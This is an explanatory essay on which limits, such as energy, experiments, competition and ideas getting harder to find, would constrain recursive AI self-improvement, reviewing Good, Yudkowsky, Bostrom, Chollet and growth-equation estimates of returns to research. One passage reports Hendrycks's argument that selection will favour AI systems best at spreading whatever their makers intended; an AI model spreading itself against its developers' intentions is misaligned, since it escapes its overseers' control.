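# Which limits from competition and scarce resources would survive recursive self-improvement in AI

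## What limits people, firms and organisms, and what self-improvement might change

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. How far and how fast this could go depends on what limits it. People, companies and living things all fall short of their aims because food and fuel run out, lives are short, competitors force bad choices, and the easy discoveries come first. Some of these limits come from having a human body and a brain of a certain size, while others would hold back anything that acts in the world, however intelligent. Many are hard to classify, and much of the disagreement about how fast AI will progress is over those.

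### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who expected ultraintelligent machines to one day design all later machines (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). In a famous passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth), which did not happen, but his argument does not depend on the date.

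The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend. Suppose the machine's first successor is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the next 5 points better, the next 2.5, and so on. Improvement never stops, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good's premises allow this as well as an explosion, because they leave open how large each gain is and how long each round takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky starts from the same paragraph and asks what return a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He calls that an open problem. Every constraint on self-improvement is in effect a reason the return might be low or might fall.

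### What self-improvement means now

Recursive self-improvement could give AI progress a modest boost and then fade. It is called an intelligence explosion if each advance makes the next one come faster for a sustained period. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people argue mainly about how fast it would be and how many actors would take part. A takeoff could happen without an intelligence explosion, for instance if ordinary research on ever larger computers reached that level over thirty years.

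People use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, which causes confusion. Ord applies it to everything from cases where humans still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement in this narrow sense has not begun, and Anthropic wrote that it was "not there yet". Ord's wider sense is more useful for studying constraints, and it describes something already under way. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found at a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts that AI companies already use their best models to build better ones. By November 2026 the abbreviation RSI was common enough at OpenAI that the company published a piece on it without spelling it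 out, as the software developer Willison (2026) noticed.

Self-improvement in today's AI happens through research, rather than through a program rewriting its own source code, as in the older picture. A model consists mainly of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no one can read through them and edit in a better idea. Instead, an AI system proposes a change to the training method, writes code to test it, and reads the results after chips run the test. Changes that work go into the next model. Toner and colleagues report a small example in which an employee of a leading AI company used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have written.

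The nearest thing to a program rewriting itself is an AI agent that edits its own "harness", meaning the instructions, tools and stored notes around the model. Even there, most research is modest in scope. Chen, Wang and Qu (*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that nearly all concern "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard such as a test suite or a proof checker. Very few let the system change the standard too. The survey covers only published work, and they note that outsiders can see the most advanced practice, inside the leading companies, only to the extent that those companies publish it.

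A program that rewrote its own code on one computer might avoid most of the limits that slow down a research laboratory. But an AI system that improves its successor by doing research needs chips, electricity, test results and time, and it works inside a company with competitors.

### Eight constraints

A constraint is a mechanism that makes an agent fall short of its aims or stops it from improving further. Eight kinds come up repeatedly in the debate over takeoff.

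Energy and materials are scarce. A bear, for example, hibernates because there is too little to eat in winter. Thinkers are also slow and short-lived. A surgeon trains for about fifteen years and works for perhaps thirty, and the next surgeon has to start again from school biology. This constraint looked weakest to Good, who guessed that computers would send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain does.

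Ideas get harder to find, much as later boats on a new fishing ground have to go further out than the first ones did and catch less. Economists who model research call this the "fishing-out" effect, Ord notes, and it appears in their equations as a drag on progress that grows with what people have already discovered. Research also depends on experiments. A wheat breeder may think of an excellent cross in an afternoon, but the crop still takes a season to show whether it works, and a cleverer breeder waits just as long for that particular crop.

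Competition takes effort even when nobody gains from it. Trees in a forest put most of their growth into tall trunks, though each would get about the same light if they all stayed short. A single tree that stayed short would die in the shade. Natural selection works differently because it doesn't require anyone to see a rival or make a choice. Whatever copies itself best becomes common, whether or not it is useful. For example, a line of cells that divides faster than its neighbours can spread through a body and kill it, which also kills the cells.

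Members of a group also coordinate poorly, even when they want the same thing. For example, two teams in one firm might build the same tool because neither knows about the other. In the models Ord reviews, this is the "stepping-on-toes" effect, where doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output.

Finally, some problems are too hard to compute in the time available. The economist Herbert Simon used chess as an example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). From a position in the middle of a game, eight further moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ different sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about thirty million years. More speed helps little, because each of the sixteen moves multiplies the number of sequences by about thirty. A computer a million times faster could look only about four moves further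 ahead in the same time, two by each player.

Chess players ignore almost all possible sequences of moves. Simon tried looking only for clearly won positions and working through the opponent's replies to the moves that led there, which left him fewer than a hundred sequences to examine. He used such cases to argue against the textbook "economic man," who knows all the options and always picks the best. Simon called his alternative bounded rationality, meaning rational choice by an agent with limited information and computing capacity. Such an agent simplifies a problem until it is manageable, often by deciding in advance what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard. In Simon's example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and judges each offer against that figure as it arrives.

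The concept has since spread well beyond economics, and it applies to more than just people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under standard theory, the bettor should work out the digit, since it follows from what they already know, but doing so is a waste if the computing costs more than the prize. A faster computer would make more such bets worth working out, but some digits would always be too remote to be worth computing.

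### Four fates

Simon also observed that part of what people call an agent's environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. An animal's top running speed limits its choices just as a river does, and so does the amount it can compute. Any account of rational choice has to draw a line between what an agent controls and what it must take as given. A person must take the speed and size of their brain as given, but AI systems that do AI research can work on their counterparts of both. Self-improvement therefore moves that line, though how far is an open question.

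Four things can happen to a constraint when an AI improves itself. The constraint may disappear because the mechanism behind it has no counterpart in a machine. It may loosen, with the same mechanism setting a higher limit. It may change form, with a different mechanism replacing the old one and having a similar effect. Or it may hold for any agent, however redesigned, because it follows from physics, mathematics or the presence of other agents.

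Energy use illustrates all four. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day, according to Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*. That is little for what the brain does, but a large share of the body's energy. Herculano-Houzel, in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), puts the brain at 2% of the body's mass and 20% of its energy use, and argues that the brain's energy use depends on its number of neurons, each of which uses a roughly fixed amount.

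The hours an animal spends finding food, times the calories it finds per hour, must cover the needs of its body and its neurons. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) calculates that a 110-kilogram gorilla needs about 3,700 kilocalories a day to support itself and 33 billion neurons. Evolution has loosened this limit before. Some researchers credit cooking, which would have given early humans more calories from the same food. Cornélio and colleagues dispute that, since brains were growing long before there is good evidence of controlled fire. In their version of the model, the number of neurons depends mostly on how much food an hour of foraging brings in.

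A data centre, a building full of computers that train and run AI models, doesn't depend on foraging and digestion for its power, and its hardware doesn't have to fit inside a skull. It can therefore use far more power than a brain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. At 20 watts each, the site's supply would run some fifty million human brains. The estimate is rough, since Epoch AI's figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, but an error of that size would hardly affect the comparison with a brain. Power for AI can also grow much faster. Evolution took millions of years to enlarge the brain's energy supply,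 while developers take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

However, developers' access to this power is limited. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) describes slow grid connections, a supply crunch in gas turbines and a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, which the agency expects to last at least through the end of 2027. It also reports local opposition to new sites and a growing dependence on outside investors. These constraints differ from hunger, but they limit growth in a similar way. Anthropic likewise lists chip fabrication and grid growth among the things that might hold AI back instead of a shortage of intelligence.

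A limit that has loosened can also tighten again as demand grows. The IEA finds that the energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet it projects that the electricity use of all data centres will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours. It attributes the increase to more people using AI and to newer uses, such as long tasks that AI agents carry out on their own, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

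Under Landauer's principle in physics, erasing information always uses some energy, so any agent would still need a minimum amount of energy to compute. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) estimates that the best current chips use about a billion times that minimum. Because chips are so far from this limit, turbines and the grid will constrain computing more for many years.

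"Energy" thus covers several constraints, as do most of the eight. Whether rivalry or the need for experiments survives self-improvement depends on which mechanism we mean.

### Five positions

At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. In the wider literature, these assumptions fall into five positions, some of which are compatible.

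Yudkowsky holds that most limits on human thinkers come from the brain and would disappear in a machine able to redesign itself, a point he debated with the economist Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth accept that ideas get harder to find but argue, using a growth equation from economics, that AI labour could multiply fast enough to outpace the difficulty. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, expects compute, experiments and data to stay scarce however much thinking AI can supply. Hanson expects advances to spread among many developers, so that they keep competing and no single project leaves the rest behind. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will keep acting on AI systems and will favour those best at spreading, whatever their makers intended.

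## The view that most limits belong to brains and disappear in machines

People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this history is a poor guide to what a self-improving AI could do. Farming, science and computers brought large gains, Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), but people could not use those gains to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve its equivalents of all three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014).

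### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky illustrates his question about the returns on reinvested intelligence with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the uranium pile led, on average, to k further neutrons, so the reaction would grow if k was above 1 and die out if it was below 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had reached the same k by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

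For an AI, how soon an improvement produces gains matters as well as how large they are. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer quick improvements, such as rewriting code or renting existing computers, to chip factories that take years to build. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year, the second grows more than 6,000-fold. He predicts that a self-improving AI would have a k well above 1, with short delays.

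Most of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Suppose a mutation let an early human do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking was worth little, later generations should have kept the saving and ended up with smaller brains. Their brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring made each additional bit of brain more valuable, much as efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which he considers a small increase for such a large gain in ability. This counts against any model where each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

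But this argument measures value in surviving offspring, and a slight edge over rivals can bring many offspring without adding much to the ability to do science. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened to some degree, if people competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest.

His argument from cumulative evolution relies on the mathematics of natural selection. A mutation that raises its carriers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. If later improvements to the brain had brought only a hundredth of that advantage, each would have needed over two million years to spread and would nearly always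 have died out first. Yet the path from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ancestor that walked upright, to modern humans took about five million years, and the later stages do not seem to have gone more slowly than the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky grants that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as human brains evolved, so the brain need not have become easier to improve. His argument requires only that it did not become much harder. Natural selection acted on the brain from outside, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would get better at doing so as it became more capable, and he expects the same curve to turn sharply upwards. The fossil record stops at humans, so it cannot show how hard it is to improve on human intelligence. But he notes that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and he sees no reason for the difficulty to jump just above our level.

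Speed matters because discoveries build on one another. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so a person can think through at most about a hundred steps in sequence in that time. A computer processor of 2013 could run about a billion. How far this would speed up research depends on the field. Most laboratories close at night because researchers need sleep, which suggests that people set the pace there. Astronomers already book every minute on the big telescopes, so thinking twice as fast would gain them little. Yudkowsky expects a fast AI to spend some time waiting for its instruments, and he thinks better algorithms would matter more than raw speed.

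Yudkowsky is scornful of how much people gain by working in large groups. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of amateurs and young masters, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that minds linked only by speech combine poorly, whereas AIs could copy skills directly from one another. He later added that the evidence was weaker than he had thought, because Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game.

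These inefficiencies reduce the computing power an AI would need to compete with humanity. Seven billion brains with 10¹⁴ connections each, firing a hundred times a second, perform nearly 10²⁶ operations a second. Yudkowsky thinks the effective figure for science is far lower, since most people are not scientists, and those who are spend decades in school, sleep every night and repeat one another's work. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete.

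### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's version of the argument fits on one line, which an online reading group's guide to his book, *Superintelligence 6*, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither has a natural unit, so the equation cannot forecast anything by itself, but made-up numbers can illustrate how it behaves. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 1 and a recalcitrance of 10. People working on it supply an effort of 1 a year. When the AI takes over the work, its effort equals its current intelligence.

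| Who does the work, and what happens to recalcitrance | Years from 1 to 2 | Years from 2 to 4 | Years from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People; stays at 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| The AI; stays at 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| The AI; halves each time intelligence doubles | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| The AI; doubles each time intelligence doubles | 10 | 20 | 40 |

How fast a self-improving AI gains intelligence depends on how the difficulty of improving it, called recalcitrance, changes. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the equation gives infinite intelligence within ten years, so something outside the equation would have to stop the growth. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the AI's growing effort only offsets the growing difficulty, and progress is as slow as when people did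 the work.

Bostrom expects effort to increase once AI reaches human level, first because success attracts investment and then because the AI contributes more itself. He calls the point where the AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement the "crossover". He also expects recalcitrance to be low for a while. A project could buy much more hardware, and an AI that could read well might quickly absorb the whole internet. Finding a single missing insight might also make much of others' earlier work usable. He concludes that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, although he does not rule out decades.

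Crossover is hard to reach, as a calculation in *Superintelligence 6* shows. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, but its staff spent only 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would gain only 0.05% in speed. A tool has to do a large share of the work before improving it speeds up the next improvement by much. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the mouse while building tools to help them build better tools. The team never pulled far ahead of anyone, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's tools and human brains, which did take over the world, largely to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output turns into its input.

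One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubts that the easy gains would remain once AI reached human level. Reading the internet and buying more computers do not require human-level intelligence, so developers would probably have done both before then.

### Why evolution left the brain as it is

If the brain could be so much better, why has evolution not already made it so? In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg use this question to test proposals for enhancing human beings. They accept three kinds of answer. The tradeoffs may have changed since our ancestors evolved. The traits that increase the number of surviving descendants may differ from the traits we value. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the better design. If none of these applies, the apparent improvement probably has a hidden drawback.

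The test was meant for drugs, genes and surgery, but it also works for the features of the brain that Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect a machine to escape.

Evolution limited the brain's power supply to about 20 watts and restricted the size of the skull because of tradeoffs that have since changed. A newborn's brain uses about 60% of the energy its body burns, so a brain that needed more would have endangered mother and child when food was scarce. The head also had to pass through a birth canal that upright walking kept narrow. Modern farming and caesarean sections have relaxed both limits for people, and neither limit applies to a data centre.

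Human lifespan is limited mainly because natural selection favours long life only as far as it leads to more descendants, even though a physicist who stayed sharp for three hundred years would be very valuable to physics. Bostrom and Sandberg add that some genes help early in life and do harm later, and that evolution can take a very long time to separate the two effects. An AI's abilities do not age with its hardware, since its operators can move the same stored numbers to new machines.

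Slow neurons are an example of the third answer. Cells build with proteins in water, using weak chemical forces, and Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have produced fast silicon chips this way. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's comparison, in which a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Signals can also travel about two million times as fast between the parts of a computer as between neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to an earlier chapter.

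The brain makes up for slow parts by running an enormous number of them at once, so faster parts would not make a computer think ten million times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky estimates from the brain's connections and firing rates that it performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, which around ten of today's best AI chips could match. Sotala, who has catalogued the advantages of digital minds, cites a much higher estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second for software that copies a particular brain in detail. That would take between a thousand and ten billion chips. How much faster than a person an AI can think depends on how much of the brain's activity it needs to reproduce, which nobody can work out from the speed of a neuron.

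Evolution also could not produce a way to copy a trained mind. A surgeon's skill is stored in the strengths of trillions of connections, and genes carry instructions for growing a brain but no record of what it later learns. No series of small, useful mutations leads to an organ that could read those connections and rebuild them in someone else's head. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, which a computer can easily copy. Of all the advantages on this list, copying may matter most for research, because one expensive training run can supply any number of workers.

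Bostrom and Sandberg say that passing the test removes only one reason to doubt an enhancement, which may still fail for other reasons. One of their examples also shows where the test stops being useful. A peacock's tail is costly, and the species would be better off if all males had small ones. Evolution cannot shrink the tails because peahens ignore a male with a small one. But an engineer who shortened one male's tail would not help him either, because the tail is a product of competition and redesigning an individual does not remove its competitors.

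### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, rejected the whole approach in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture, and cannot be increased by improving the brain alone. A human brain in an octopus's body, he wrote, might not survive for more than a few days, and a gifted child raised in the jungle would not invent science. He also noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In Chollet's view, AI is a product of civilisation as a whole, including its books, computers and billions of brains, so a single superhuman AI could no more produce its own successor than a single human could. He added that when one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

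Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied to each of these points in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He answered that the theorem covers mostly worlds without any pattern, and ours has plenty. His example was a rule by Laplace for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads next at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two in three. The rule has no advantage if the coin is fair, but its estimates soon approach the bias of any other coin, so in a world of biased coins it is more general than a fixed guess. People are more general still because they can also spot alternating patterns, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why nothing could be more general than people.

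He replied to the point about geniuses that even Einstein had an ordinary human brain with small variations, which tells us little about a brain a hundred times the size. Chimpanzees also live in an environment with bottlenecks, and that did not stop humans from becoming much more capable than chimpanzees. He also argued that although a mind needs some experience of the world, it may not need much. His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, and within three days it had passed everything humans had learned about the game.

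But Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games cheaply, and every game has a clear winner. Someone testing a new drug, or a new way to train a large AI model, has to wait and pay for each result. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence against Chollet's view on problems that a computer can simulate in full, but weaker evidence on other problems.

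Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up fiftyfold. Making the computers a thousand times faster instead, with ordinary researchers, would speed it up fivefold at most. He accepted that computer speed would limit progress, but he thought that brains were the tighter limit and that even an AI heavily slowed by its hardware would be very fast by human standards.

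Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains a stronger form of Chollet's point about civilisation. Humans may have outdone chimpanzees mainly because they crossed a single threshold, when language let knowledge build up across generations. If so, that can happen only once, and an AI would gain nothing by crossing it again. Yudkowsky replied that it would be odd if such a young species had already passed every threshold of this kind. Humans may also have gone only a little way past this one, since they still cannot pass on a complete skill the way a computer copies a file.

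### What language models confirmed and upset

Much of what Bostrom wrote about copying has proved true of language models. A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, each with everything the model has learned. Language models are also evidence against Chollet's claim that AI systems are bound to specialise narrowly, because training a network to predict text gave it some ability in law, programming, translation and many other fields. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, language models started from human writing, the record of civilisation in which Chollet said most human intelligence is stored.

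Models also absorbed a large part of the internet during training, well before they reached human level, as the comment under *Superintelligence 6* had predicted. A capable AI could therefore no longer make the sudden jump that Bostrom imagined from reading everything for the first time.

Hardware has turned out to matter much more than Yudkowsky expected. In 2013 he wrote that AI had always been mainly about software, and he considered it pointless to predict AI from trends in computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but more than a hundred times as many parameters, and it could do far more. Each tenfold increase in training compute tends to cut a model's error in predicting text by a roughly constant percentage. This is close to the pattern that Yudkowsky thought human evolution had ruled out, in which steady gains require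 exponentially more resources, although small reductions in error have sometimes brought large new abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Better algorithms have lowered the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, but developers have mostly used the savings to train more capable models, so training bills have kept rising.

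Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this. Among the ways an intelligence explosion might start, he listed somebody with money throwing "an unprecedented amount of computing power" at algorithms that scaled tolerably well. His expectation of short delays fits less well. Improving the central abilities of a language model has usually meant a new training run, which takes weeks or months on a very large number of chips, so many of the gains arrive late, like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor.

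His best-known example of a shortcut has also been tested. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to predict how proteins fold could soon develop molecular nanotechnology, tiny factories that assemble things molecule by molecule, and then faster computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this prediction problem for single proteins in 2020. It was a specialised program with no general intelligence, and it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Biologists found it extremely useful, but no molecular factories followed in the next five years. Predicting the shapes was evidently not the main obstacle, though a much more capable AI might still find the route he had in mind.

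Finally, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving mind either to get stuck or to break through into very fast growth, with only a narrow band of slow, steady progress in between. That band is at least wide enough to include the past several years, in which AI systems have helped to build their successors, first by suggesting lines of code and later by running experiments. But people have done much of the work throughout, and his prediction was about a mind that improves itself without outside help.

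## The view that ideas get harder to find but AI labour can outpace it

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend called Moore's law. The pace held roughly steady only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found similar patterns in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

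Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth expect AI research to get harder in the same way, but think that AI labour could grow faster than the difficulty. Thomas Houlden, Davidson's colleague at the research group Forethought, agrees, as does the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo.

Moore's law shows that progress can be fast even when ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort behind chips grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. The return was far lower in the US economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15% (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). There, a doubling of effort produced only about a quarter of a doubling in productivity.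 Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but by very different amounts.

The figure for the whole economy is also less certain than it looks. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data and, by the usual statistical standard, could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. They argue that anyone who thinks it did needs reasons from outside the data.

### Jones's equation

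Jones had published an equation for this process in 1995, and most recent models of self-improving AI start from it:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In AI research, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever the compute needed for a given level of ability halves. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant reflecting how productive each researcher is.

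The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, the "stepping-on-toes" effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much (2^0.6).

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

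growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about 30% unless more researchers join. A fixed number of researchers could keep A growing exponentially forever if β were zero, because ideas would never get harder to find.

For growth to hold steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times each time L doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to research. It was about 5 for Moore's law and about a quarter for the US economy. When people do the research, a lower r means that the same progress takes more research effort, but progress doesn't create more researchers, whatever the value of r.

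### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with total compute C. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Ord writes this as L = C · A. Putting it into the growth equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the result is an intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller, growth slows. The dividing line is r = λ/β = 1.

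Ord instead uses r for the exponent on A in the formula for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 as defined here and 1.1 in Ord's notation.

The effects of small differences in β take a while to appear. The table below assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

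| β | r | Eleventh doubling takes | First ten doublings take | First twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 months | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 12 months | 7 years | 21 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as efficient. They take a little under twice as long in the bottom row as in the top row, and twenty doublings take almost four times as long. In the first year or two, an observer would find it hard to tell which row described their situation.

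In the top row, the equation also gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. According to Ord, people who use the equation think only that it could fit well for a while, perhaps over many factors of ten, before some limit applies.

r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give an example in which the first doubling takes one month and there is no duplication, so λ is 1. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. With λ at 0.6, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before if r is 3, and 20% longer if r is 0.7. Duplication therefore makes both speedups and slowdowns more gradual.

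Duplication matters even more at the moment of automation. Eth and Davidson expect that a company with AI able to replace its researchers could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. A thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress 63-fold if λ is 0.6, but only about eightfold if λ is 0.3. Their own cautious guess is that the time software efficiency takes to double might fall from about six months to one or two.

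Because of this initial jump, progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. In one of their examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. AI capacity doubles about 30 times in the first year. It was doubling about six times a year when they were writing, so the first year brings about five years of progress at the old rate. The second year brings about one and a half years' worth, and the third about one. People living through the first year might reasonably think an intelligence explosion had begun.

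The equation also leaves out improvements in the AI workers' ability. Because A measures efficiency, growth in A means more workers of the same ability, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". An AI company could also put research into making the workers cleverer, and would presumably choose whichever mix worked best, so Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound. The AI Futures Project's model includes one kind of cleverness, "research taste", which is skill at choosing which experiments to run. A researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment, so improving taste can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas even when the number of experiments stays the same.

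### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates come from Erdil and colleagues, who fitted Jones's equation to the US economy and to five kinds of software.

| Field | Period | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if effort helps at all |
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
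| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Learning by trial and error | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. For learning by trial and error, the researchers measured how much experience a program needs, rather than how much computing power.

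Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength. Its central estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value above 1. For each of the last four fields, the researchers had only one average rate of improvement for the whole period, so they filled the gap with prior assumptions about which values were plausible. They warn that the real uncertainty is wider than the intervals show.

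A simple estimate of r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, is reliable only once growth has settled into a steady pace. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from the full analysis. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so Stockfish's faster gains could not have lasted.

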